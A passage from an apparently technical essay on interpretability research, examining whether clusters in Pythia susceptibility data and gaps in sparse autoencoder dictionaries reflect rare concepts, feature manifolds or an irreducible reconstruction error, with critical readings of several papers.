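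This is the clearest way the method itself favours the edge, and it does not depend on the dimension. The known remedy is to vary how far each search spreads. Leskovec and colleagues did this with the same local search method on other networks, using about 100 settings and starting the shortest searches from every point. Gordon and colleagues used one setting. In the two-dimensional example, a search that covered only 300 points would find the group with 5% of its connections leaving, because a featureless region of that size scores higher, at 0.058.

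Keeping only the lowest score per search can also miss smaller groups that sit inside larger ones. Leskovec and colleagues found a good group of five people and a better one of 17 in a standard test case for clustering, a network of friendships among the 34 members of a karate club. In the power grid, a well-separated set of 19 nodes lies inside one of 883. The smaller groups appear as dips in the curve of conductance against size, but a rule that reports only the lowest point of the curve would leave them out.

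A cluster must have at least 20 points, so a pattern that occurs on fewer than one in 39,000 of the sampled tokens cannot form its own cluster either.

### How much of the cloud the clusters cover

The clusters appear to include more of the points than the thin fringe that the word "edge" suggests. Gordon and colleagues do not state the total coverage, but 510 clusters with a mean size of 976 give about 498,000 memberships, or 64% of the 780,000 points.

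The 64% coverage figure is correct only if clusters share no members. The paper states that each token pair belongs to exactly one cluster, but the published pseudocode does not guarantee this. It removes the members of an accepted cluster from the list of seeds but not from the graph, so a later search can include them in a second cluster. If the authors ran the algorithm as written, 64% is an upper bound on coverage, and the paper gives no useful lower bound.

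The labels give some reason to suspect that clusters overlap. For example, two clusters both consist of opening parentheses after function names in mathematics exercises. They may share members, or the algorithm may have split one pattern into two separate groups.

If 64% of the points belonged to groups that stand apart, about two in three random seeds would start inside such a group. But Gordon and colleagues report that early seeds almost always land in the main body. Either the clusters share many members, or a search started from many of those members would have found no cluster. In the second case, the same token can count as "edge" or "middle" depending on which seed the algorithm draws.

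The paper's main text, unlike the pseudocode, describes removing the discovered nodes "from consideration". If that meant deleting them from the graph, no point could belong to two clusters, but the deletions would create a different problem. Each rejected search would leave a hole of about 10,000 points, and any small part of the main body between several holes would look well separated because its neighbors had been deleted. Releasing the list of members for each cluster would settle both questions.

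Coverage of points is also a generous measure of what the clusters explain, because a few large clusters contribute a lot to it. Of the 12 clusters examined in detail, nine have 330 members or fewer, and the other three have 1,737, 5,122 and 7,071. The one with 5,122 is the cluster of capital letters, whose samples fitted their theme worst.

### Dense cores and small fringe groups in other networks

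Many networks of people, documents and machines also have small groups around a large core. If conductance always produced this structure, we would learn little about language models from finding it in susceptibility data.

Leskovec and colleagues examined over 100 large networks, including friendship sites, citations, web pages and email. For each network they plotted the lowest conductance they could find at each group size. The best groups usually had between 10 and 100 members, and often a single link connected them to the rest of the network. Leskovec and colleagues call pieces attached this way whiskers. On average, whiskers held about 40% of a network's nodes and 20% of its links. Above about 100 members, the best groups became steadily less well separated and blended into the core.

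But this does not hold for every network. In road networks and grids, larger groups score better. Leskovec and colleagues found the same in the closest comparison to the susceptibility graph, a set of 20,000 points on a rolled-up sheet, each linked to its ten nearest neighbours. In a well-mixed random network, all sizes score about equally badly. Jeub, Balachandran and colleagues (2014) tested three search methods in *Think Locally, Act Locally* and found the same three possibilities: the best small groups can score better than the best large ones, about the same, or worse. A featureless cloud of low dimension would therefore not produce hundreds of small, well-separated groups, so the clusters in Pythia-14M probably reflect something in the data.

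The susceptibility graph also lacks the usual cause of whiskers, which is sparsity. Most of the networks that Leskovec and colleagues studied are very sparse, with a median of about six links per node, and in a sparse network even random wiring leaves small pieces attached by one link. They note that sufficiently dense random networks have no such pieces. Every point in the susceptibility graph has at least 45 links, so a group is unlikely to be loosely attached to the rest by chance.

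These studies do undermine the assumption that what remains after removing the fringe has no structure. *Algorithmic and Statistical Perspectives on Large-Scale Data Analysis* (2010) reports that when one removes every whisker, the remaining core again has its best groups at small sizes, with a new fringe around a smaller core. Which points count as the "edge" therefore depends on what one has already removed. One could run the same experiment with susceptibilities by deleting the 510 clusters, relinking the remaining points to their nearest neighbours, and repeating the search. If the second search produced groups that people could name, the main body left by the first search had structure.

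A dense core can also consist of groups that overlap. Yang and Leskovec (2012), in *Structure and Overlaps of Communities in Networks*, studied six networks in which they could define groups without looking at the links, for example from the interest groups that users of a blogging site had joined. They found that pairs of members are more likely to be linked where groups overlap than elsewhere in the groups. On the blogging site, the probability of a link is about one in 100,000 for two random users and nearly 80% for two users who share eight groups. Most clustering methods are built on the assumption that overlaps have few links, so they tend to merge two overlapping groups or report the overlap as a group of its own. A core made of many overlapping communities therefore shows up in their results as one mass.

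The parallel between social networks and tokens is suggestive but loose. People who share more groups have more chances to be connected, whereas the nearest-neighbour graph starts with 45 links per point regardless of how many patterns a token follows. Two tokens that share one pattern may also differ in several others, which pushes them apart. The social networks therefore show that a crowded core can be full of meaningful groups, but they don't show that this is true of the main body of the susceptibility cloud.

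Conductance measures how well a set is separated from the outside but, as Jeub and colleagues point out, ignores how the set is organised inside. They therefore divide a group's conductance by its internal conductance, the conductance of the best split of the group into two parts. A good group has a low ratio because it is easy to separate from the rest and hard to split. This ratio would help check the cluster that combines closing HTML tags with citations. If that cluster splits easily, its label describes two units.

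### Evidence that the groups are real

Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with random sets of points, whose conductance is close to 1. This shows that not every set would pass, but the test is easy because any compact region, including the featureless blocks in the grid, has lower conductance than a random set. A stricter comparison would use regions of the same size as the clusters, grown around random points.

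It is more persuasive that the clusters from Pythia-14M keep a conductance well below 1 on graphs built from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. There would be no particular reason for a patch of the main body that happened to be compact in one model to stay together in five others. But most clusters contain only a few different tokens, and tokens of the same kind may stay close in any model. Conductance also measures cohesion rather than position, so a band of related tokens inside the main body could score well below 1 too.

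The other control uses plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights to test whether the shape of the loss matters, and it seems to. This version's 288 clusters have a mean size of 567 instead of 976 and less variety among their tokens. By the same multiplication as before, they cover at most 21% of the points, compared with 64%. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 71% to 87%, so the components responded more alike and left less variation for the clustering to use.

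This control does not show what the algorithm does with vectors that have no groups, because the noise is in the weights, while the tokens, text and trained model are all real. To measure how many false clusters the algorithm produces, one would have to run it on artificial vectors that match the real ones in overall spread and correlations but have no groups.

The Gaussian control does bear on the edge view, however, because it changes which concepts form clusters. The opening angle bracket of an HTML tag forms four clusters with the usual susceptibilities and none with the Gaussian version, although the closing-tag token "</" still has one. The model and the text are the same in both cases, and the concept is equally easy to name, so whether it stands apart from the crowd depends on how one measures the model's response.

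Results for the larger Pythia models point the same way. When Gordon and colleagues repeated the whole search on each of them, the number of clusters fell, though not steadily:

| Parameters in the model | Clusters | Share of the smallest model's count | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 100% | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 70% | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 50% | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 61% | 158 |
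| 410 million | 241 | 47% | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 49% | 410 |

Nearly all of these clusters have a recognisable theme, and most of the themes had already appeared in Pythia-14M. It would be odd if larger models had learned fewer patterns, and the authors do not suggest this. Besides groups blurring together when a model responds to more patterns, they offer two possible causes: weights are harder to sample in a larger model, and distances become noisier with more coordinates.

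The number of coordinates can't be the whole explanation. Pythia-31M and Pythia-70M have the same number of components but differ by 104 clusters, and Pythia-160M has more of both than Pythia-70M. Sampling is a plausible cause, because every model had 400 recorded weight settings although the largest has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. The loss also counted more heavily in the two largest models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Separating these causes would require more samples from one of the larger models. If its number of clusters then rose towards 510, noise had hidden the missing clusters.

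Whatever the cause, the two results for Pythia-1.4B show that the search misses coherent groups. The 510 clusters from the smallest model remain coherent on Pythia-1.4B's graph, but a new search of that graph finds only 249. Even if each of the 249 matched a different one of the 510, 261 would have no cluster of their own. Some of these may have merged with others, and some may be only weakly coherent. But people have already named these groups, and the algorithm does not pick them out in this model, so its failure to find a group in the main body is weak evidence that no nameable group is there.

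## The case that the remainder is many rare concepts

A clustering search can't find a concept that hardly ever occurs in its sample. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about once in the sample Gordon and colleagues used, either as an isolated point or somewhere in the main body. According to the rare-concept view, much of what current tools leave out is ordinary concepts that are about this rare.

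Chris Olah gave the best-known version of this view in *Circuits Updates* (2024), published by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's largest dictionary at the time had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but its model Claude could also describe small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah assumed at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood and concluded that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found. He added that a model may have features for individual memorised passages, which would be rarer still. Such features could be the vast majority, though less important because they are so uncommon.

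The estimate depends on the model having a separate feature for each coffee shop. The model might instead represent a shop by combining fairly common features for coffee, a street and a neighbourhood. In that case, the lack of a latent for the shop would not mean that the dictionary had missed a feature.

### Reading a firing-frequency histogram

Researchers usually look for rare features in a histogram of firing frequencies. They run the model on a large sample of text, count the tokens on which each latent is active, and divide by the total number of tokens. The horizontal scale is logarithmic, so a latent that fires on one token in 100 is at −2 and one that fires on one in 10,000 is at −4. Each bar's height shows how many latents fire at that frequency. Dense latents are at the far right, above −1. Dead latents, which never fire, need a separate bar because zero has no logarithm.

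A tall bar in the histogram can represent little activity. Ten thousand latents that each fire on one token in 100,000 add only 0.1 to $L_0$, while ten latents that each fire on a fifth of all tokens add 2. The left end of the histogram also depends on sample size. A latent that fires once in a million tokens on average has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of a million tokens, and would then look dead.

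The histogram also moves left as a dictionary grows, whatever the new latents represent. The latents' firing frequencies add up to $L_0$, so their average is $L_0$ divided by the number of latents. If $L_0$ is 64, the average latent fires on one token in 256 in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, and on one in 8,192 in a dictionary of 524,288. Rarer latents in a larger dictionary therefore support the rare-concept view only if they also represent rarer concepts.

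### Rare latents that were not rare concepts

In one early case, rare latents did not correspond to rare concepts. After Anthropic published its first large SAE study in 2023, Neel Nanda replicated it on a one-layer model in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. About 60% of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and they formed a separate hump in the histogram of firing frequencies. Counting each latent as a concept would have wrongly suggested that the SAE had mostly learned rare concepts.

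But nearly all the latents in this group detected the same thing. An SAE's encoder gives each latent a direction that determines when it fires. For 97.5% of the group, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average, where 1 means identical. On one input, 95% of them fired together. Their decoder directions, however, varied widely. The group also contributed very little, since removing it lowered Nanda's reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

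Nobody has fully explained the group. A second SAE with a different random start had nearly the same shared direction, so Nanda suspected that it reflected something real in the model. But when he forced training away from that direction, a new group formed around another one, and a two-layer model produced few such latents. One suggestion in the discussion of his post was that these latents were slowly dying. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so one that rarely fires would take a long time to die completely.

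### How common a concept must be to get a latent

A better test starts with a list of concepts and checks whether the SAE has a latent for each. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did this with SAEs of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's large models. It took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. It also counted how often each concept's name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

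Common elements almost always had a latent and rare ones did not. The larger the SAE, the rarer the concepts it covered. In each of the three SAEs, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a latent was slightly below

$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\mathrm{alive}}},$$

where $N_{\mathrm{alive}}$ is the number of latents that are not dead. The largest SAE had only about 12 million of these, so a concept needed to occur roughly once in 12 million tokens. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided.

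By this rule, an SAE needs about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. It would also need more training data. If learning a concept takes 100 occurrences, a concept this rare requires 100 billion tokens.

The measurement covers only concepts with one-word names, and a search for "lead" also finds text unrelated to the metal. The SAEs' training data closely resembled Claude's own, so a missing latent for a rare element might mean that the SAE failed to learn a feature or that Claude never had one. The group also found that Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. This is evidence against the second explanation, at least for London.

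Even then, the reconstruction may still contain the information about the other boroughs. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Their test measures which concepts have their own latent, so the share of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct could be much smaller than the share of concepts without one.

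Rarity may cause similar gaps in image models. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an SAE had no dedicated latent for purple underparts, a label in a dataset of bird photographs. The study attributes this to how few of the photographs show purple underparts.

### How much is missing depends on what one counts

Zipf's law describes many collections in which a few items are very common and most are rare. In its simplest form, the frequency of the $i$-th most common item is proportional to $1/i$. Suppose that a model has 100 million concepts with frequencies of this kind, and that a dictionary has learned the commonest million. It then has 1% of the concepts. The share of all occurrences that it covers is

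$$\frac{1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{10^6}}{1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{10^8}} \approx \frac{14.4}{19.0} \approx 76\%.$$

The same dictionary therefore misses 99% of the concepts but only 24% of their occurrences. If all concepts have the same strength when present and their directions barely overlap, it also misses about a quarter of the variance. If each token carries ten concepts on average, the dictionary misses about 2.4 of them. If the concepts also occur independently, more than 90% of tokens have at least one concept that the dictionary cannot represent.

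Ten million latents would raise the coverage of occurrences from 76% to 88%, and reaching 100% would take another 90 million.

These figures depend heavily on the exponent. If frequencies are proportional to $1/i^s$, then $s = 1$ is the simple form above, and a larger $s$ makes the tail thinner:

| Exponent $s$ | Occurrences covered by the commonest 1 million | By the commonest 10 million |
|---|---|---|
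| 0.5 | 10% | 32% |
| 0.74 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 76% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 99.93% | 99.98% |

At an exponent of 1.5, a dictionary could lack 99% of the concepts and still reconstruct almost everything, so rare concepts could not explain a large reconstruction error unless they were unusually strong. For rare concepts to account for much of the unexplained variance, the exponent would need to be around 1 or lower.

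Nobody knows the true exponent, and researchers assume very different values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use 0.5 for a set of artificial activations for testing SAEs. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, use 1.5 in a simulation. They also measured how quickly latents' firing frequencies fall with rank in two Gemma Scope SAEs, and found exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. Those measurements cover only ranks from 100 to 10,000 and describe latents, which need not correspond one to one with concepts.

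Whether a feature is worth learning also depends on its strength, not just its frequency. Learning a feature improves reconstruction by roughly its frequency times the square of its strength. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, a 2025 study of how SAEs select their active latents, uses artificial features that illustrate this.

The study includes rare features that fire on 2% of samples with a strength of 1.0 and common features that fire on 20% with a strength of 0.2. The mean squared activation is $0.02 \times 1.0^2 = 0.02$ for each rare feature and $0.2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.008$ for each common one, so an SAE gains more from learning the rare features. The concepts missing from a dictionary are therefore probably rare and weak.

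### Why a larger dictionary may not be enough

Artificial data lets researchers check which features an SAE has missed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) combined 3,200 known features into 100-dimensional activations, with about 20 features active at a time. The most common features occurred in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, enough for every feature.

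All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The most frequent 9% of features in this data account for about 59% of all occurrences, so an SAE can miss most features and still explain most of the variance.

A second experiment shows that SAEs can miss features for reasons other than rarity. Korznikov and colleagues gave every feature the same frequency, one sample in 160. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, but the other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, closely matched only three of the 3,200 features.

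Part of the difficulty with rare features lies in the training procedure. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, analyse how quickly a dictionary learns a feature's direction. For an isolated feature that is active with probability $\rho$, ordinary gradient descent moves the learned direction $\phi$ towards the correct one, $\phi^*$, at the rate

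$$\dot\phi = -\eta\,\rho\,(\phi - \phi^*),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A feature that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to learn. Adam, the optimiser behind many SAEs, reduces the disparity but does not remove it. If half a million features follow Zipf's law with exponent 1, the slowest still takes at least 700 times as long as the fastest, under simplifying assumptions.

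Vafaii and colleagues propose an SAE called BeFOND, whose update rule approximately divides out the factor $\rho$. It has no encoder and instead finds the active latents over several steps, during which latents that explain the same part of the activation suppress one another. They trained it on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and compared it with standard designs at dictionary sizes from 16,384 to 524,288.

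One test measures how well a single latent can detect a concept, averaged over 113 classification tasks. Over the full range of sizes, BeFOND's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 78.9%, while two standard designs gained only about 0.6 percentage points each. In a test of whether one can change a single attribute without disturbing others, BeFOND's score rose from 0.786 to 0.827. BeFOND used 50 million training tokens. The Gemma Scope SAE of the largest size used 8 billion and scored lower on both tests, so a shortage of data doesn't seem to be holding back the standard designs.

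Olah had left open whether dictionary learning could become efficient enough to find very rare features. BeFOND is a step toward that, but the evidence for rare concepts in a language model is still indirect. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear about five times in BeFOND's training data, and the average over 113 tasks does not show whether the gains came from rare concepts. BeFOND did detect the rarest quarter of features better than its competitors on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data. But even the rarest features in that data have a base frequency of one in 2,000, far higher than that of a concept like a particular San Francisco coffee shop.

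Engels and colleagues found that larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstruct the same contexts poorly. This is consistent with the rare-concept view, because a text about an obscure subject may contain many concepts that are too rare for either size of SAE to learn.

### Making rare concepts common

Researchers can also look for rare concepts by training an SAE on text where those concepts are more common, instead of enlarging the dictionary. Suppose the name of a disease occurs once in 10 million tokens of general text, and only in the thousandth of that text that is medical. In a purely medical collection, the name occurs once in 10,000 tokens. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a general dictionary would need about 10 million live latents to include the disease, and a medical one about 10,000. If rare concepts are what general SAEs lack, SAEs trained on one subject should find many of them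 with much smaller dictionaries.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested this by adapting general SAEs to particular subjects. For physics, they started from a sample of 9,200 tokens, searched a large web collection for similar text, and continued training a general SAE on the 13.9 million tokens they found. For comparison, they continued training the same SAE on the whole collection. They looked at the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promotes as the model's next word. The specialised SAE's latents promoted a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers, many of them physics terms. A token is only a rough stand-in for a concept, but the result is in the direction the rare-concept view predicts.

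They also changed the training objective so that it gives more weight to the worst-explained examples. For losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$, the new objective is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right).$$

When $t$ is close to zero, the objective is close to the average loss, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest loss. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2, but the objective is about 2.4 at $t = 1$ and 2.9 at $t = 10$. An SAE can therefore no longer score well while explaining a few examples badly. With this change, the latents covered still more of the rare tokens, and a language model could write explanations that better predicted when the latents fire, an improvement that specialised training alone had not produced.

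In a practical test, Muhamed and colleagues used a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. It had therefore learned to rely on gender. They removed the SAE latents most responsible for this and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. They repeated the test with only an eighth of the general SAE's latents, to imitate a dictionary with many features missing:

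| Setting | General SAE | Specialised SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full dictionary | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full dictionary, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| One eighth of the dictionary | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| One eighth, classifier retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

The specialised SAE had 908 active latents on this material, and the general one had 602. Retraining the classifier almost erases the specialised SAE's advantage with a full dictionary but not with the small one, so specialised training can evidently supply useful latents that a dictionary lacks. But gender is hardly a rare concept in general text, so the test is better evidence about coverage of a subject than about rarity.

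O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens in total. They compared these with Gemma Scope's general SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance at every level of $L_0$, and included latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and femur injuries. The example latents from a general SAE on the same text were mostly broader, such as those for the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an".

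This fits the rare-concept view, but narrower text is also easier to reconstruct for other reasons. About 94% of the examples came from a single collection of entrance-exam questions, which O'Neill and colleagues put into a uniform format. An SAE trained on them can use latents for common exam phrasing, which has little to do with rare medical concepts. Breaking down the improvement by how often each concept occurs in general text would separate the two effects.

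Explanations of the medical SAEs' latents also scored higher at predicting the latents' activity. Such scores are weak evidence that a latent matches a real feature, since Korznikov and colleagues obtained 0.87 for SAEs with parts frozen at random values and 0.90 for fully trained ones. The medical SAEs' remaining reconstruction error was harder to predict with a linear map, so missing features of the usual kind may not account for all of the remainder.

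### Do new latents go to rare concepts?

Adding latents helps with rare concepts only if training assigns the latents to them. Michaud and colleagues show why training might instead assign many of them to a single feature. Some features take a continuous range of values and trace out a curve or surface in activation space, called a feature manifold, such as the circle formed by the days of the week. An SAE can cover such a circle with a few latents, or divide it into many short arcs and give each arc its own latent. In their experiments with points on a circle, finer divisions kept lowering the loss until the SAE had dozens of latents.

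They treat training as the problem of dividing $N$ latents among features so as to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

Here $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$, $n_i$ is the number of latents it receives, and $L_i$ is the loss that remains when the feature is present. If every feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength, one latent is enough for each, and the best dictionary consists of the $N$ most frequent features, as the rare-concept view assumes.

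For a manifold, the loss may instead fall slowly, as $n^{-\beta}$ with a small $\beta$. One more latent then lowers the total loss by about $p\,\beta\,n^{-(1+\beta)}$. If the manifold is present on half of all tokens ($p = 0.5$) and $\beta = 0.05$, then after 1,000 latents, another one still lowers the loss by about 0.000018. A latent for a new on-off concept of the same size lowers it by roughly the concept's frequency, so it is better only if the concept occurs more than once in about 56,000 tokens. After a million latents, the break-even frequency is about once in 80 million tokens.

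Whether this ruins the search for rare concepts depends on how fast frequencies fall. Michaud and colleagues write the frequencies as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\alpha$ is larger and all features are manifolds of this kind, the number found grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. A single common manifold can be enough to limit how many features an SAE finds. In one simulation where only the most frequent feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

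Their evidence that real SAEs are in this situation is weak. They infer an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from the slopes measured in Gemma Scope. But they define the slope as $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 give negative values of $\alpha$, and the harmful case would not arise. They also suggest a more speculative range for $\alpha$ of 0.07 to 0.34, based on how language models improve with size. That range would still exceed the $\beta$ of about 0.05 that they measured for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions.

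They also give the best reply to the objection. On a hollow sphere, every point is the same distance from the centre, so the feature always has the same intensity. When they let the intensity vary, as it seems to in real models, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension, one for the positive direction along each axis and one for the negative. A manifold in eight dimensions would then use about 16 latents, a negligible part of a large dictionary.

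The evidence from real dictionaries is mixed. If many latents divided up one manifold, their decoder directions would nearly coincide. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in Gemma Scope, and when they examined the closest pairs in one SAE, one latent in each pair was dead. But in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs often mix the two solutions, with some latents spanning the whole manifold and others covering small regions of it. They call this dilution. Expecting only two latents per dimension therefore seems too optimistic, though dilution need not take up most of a dictionary.

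Templeton and colleagues found that larger SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had both more specific versions of a smaller SAE's latents and new latents. One San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, each more specific. In the same region, the two larger SAEs had latents about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest.

A histogram of how often latents fire can look the same whether they represent many rare concepts or divide up a common manifold. If a manifold is present on a tenth of all tokens and 1,000 latents each cover an equal part of it, each latent fires on only one token in 10,000, even though the manifold is common. The rule that a concept needs a frequency of about $1/N_{\mathrm{alive}}$ doesn't settle the matter either. Zipf's law with exponent 1 predicts this rule if the dictionary learns concepts in order of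 frequency. But if a common manifold takes most of the latents, the break-even frequency falls as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$, which is almost the same rule for $\beta = 0.05$. The number of distinct concepts per latent, however, stays roughly constant in the first case and falls as the dictionary grows in the second. Labelling random samples of latents from dictionaries of several sizes and counting the distinct concepts they represent would show which is happening.

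## What the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders contains

If the rare-concept view is right, most of what an SAE leaves out is ordinary features that a larger dictionary would learn. Engels and colleagues tested this on the error vectors. They found that part of the error behaves like missing features. Another part hardly shrinks as dictionaries grow, and they argue that it is probably something else. The evidence for the first finding is better than for the second.

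### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues fitted two linear regressions that try to predict the error vector $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$ from the activation $x$:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, \mathbb{E}\big(a\cdot x - \|e(x)\|^2\big)^2, \qquad M^* = \arg\min_M\, \mathbb{E}\,\|Mx - e(x)\|^2.$$

The vector $a^*$ predicts only the squared length of the error, and the matrix $M^*$ predicts the whole error vector. The score for both is $R^2$, the share of variance the prediction explains.

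The experiments used published SAEs for three open models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The text came from 300 passages of the Pile, each 1,024 tokens long. Excluding the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct, left about 247,000 activations, with 150,000 used for fitting and 97,000 for scoring.

The regressions accounted for 70–95% of the variance in the squared length and 15–72% of the error vector. Larger dictionaries and higher values of $L_0$ made the error vector less predictable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that the score for the vector is an average over coordinates with different variances. The score is therefore not exactly the share of the total error that a linear map can predict.

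Missing features would make an SAE's error predictable, as a small example shows. Suppose an SAE lacks two features, with strengths 3 and 2, whose directions are at right angles to each other and to everything it has learned. The squared length of the error is 9 if only the stronger feature is present, 4 if only the weaker one is, and 13 if both are. The dot product of the activation with the vector $a = (3, 2)$ in those two directions gives all three values exactly, including $3 \times 3 + 2 \times 2 = 13$ when both features are present. Multiplying the activation by a matrix that keeps only those two directions also gives the exact error vector.

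The length is harder to predict exactly when strengths vary. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the formula that Engels and colleagues derive gives a correlation of 0.90, or an $R^2$ of 0.82. (They print 0.73, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) So missing features could explain even the imperfect scores.

The regression seems to do more than restore the length missing from SAE reconstructions, which are about 10% too short. If it only restored length, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as $x$, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.5. The full activation also predicts the size of the error much better than token identity, activation length or the model's loss does, except in the first few layers, where token identity does better.

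Large and small SAEs also fail on the same tokens. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by one constant gives a good estimate of a larger SAE's error. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) found a similar correlation between the errors of SAEs and those of Lorsa, a sparse method that imitates attention heads, in three layers of the small model Pythia-160M. Some tokens therefore seem hard for sparse methods in general. Very rare features, dense components or nonlinear components could each explain this.

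### Three parts of the error

Engels and colleagues call $M^*x$ the linear error and the rest of $e(x)$ the nonlinear error. The size of the nonlinear error, as a share of the activations' variance, is

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\; \hat{x} + M^*x\big).$$

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layers with the most SAEs, this share stays roughly constant as the dictionary grows at a fixed $L_0$. It falls somewhat in four other layers, though fewer SAEs are available there. This share also falls when more latents can be active at once.

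If the nonlinear error is constant, all the improvement from a larger dictionary comes out of the linear error. Engels and colleagues therefore assume that the missing features are there too, and use the rate of improvement to estimate their share. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with $L_0$ near 60, they fitted

$$\mathrm{FVU}(W) = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317},$$

where $W$ is the number of latents. The second term shrinks as the dictionary grows, so they count it as absent features. The constant 0.186 is the error that would remain in an infinitely large dictionary. It is larger than the nonlinear error, and the difference is linear error that no number of latents removes.

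The table below assumes a nonlinear error of 0.122:

| Latents | Total FVU | Absent features | Lasting linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.200 | 0.014 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

On these figures, absent features make up 40% of the error at 16,384 latents and 15% at about a million. Halving them takes roughly nine times as many latents.

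The assumed 0.122 affects only how the constant 0.186 is split between the last two columns. Engels and colleagues describe the linear and nonlinear errors of an SAE with 16,384 latents as about equal. If they were exactly equal, the nonlinear error would be 0.155 and the lasting linear error would be 0.031.

The estimate for absent features depends on the constant, which is an extrapolation. SAEs with a million latents exist for this layer, so the total of 0.219 is within the measured range, but nobody has measured the value the curve approaches. A curve with no constant, $\mathrm{FVU} \propto W^{-0.084}$, matches the fitted curve at 16,384 and at a million latents and differs from it by only about 0.01 in between. If that curve were correct, the whole error would eventually disappear, and most of what the table counts as lasting error would be features that are very slow to learn. The constant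 also applies only at this $L_0$.

### Is there an error that no dictionary removes?

The constant term comes from a scaling law that Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fitted to SAEs for one layer of GPT-4:

$$L(W,k) = A(k)\,W^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k).$$

Here $L$ is the reconstruction error, $k$ is the number of active latents, and $B(k)$ is the error that remains however large the dictionary becomes. They suggested that activations may contain components with less structure than ordinary features, or even pure noise. They trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise and found that the error fell as $W^{-0.04}$, compared with $W^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2 activations of the same dimension. A tenfold larger dictionary would remove about 9% of the error on noise and 45% on the activations. Noise could therefore produce a nearly constant term, but the experiment does not show that the activations contain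 noise.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for the constant term in more layers. They analysed 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but only six layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate a constant. In five of the six, the law with a constant fitted better than three alternatives, including a sum of two power laws that eventually falls to zero.

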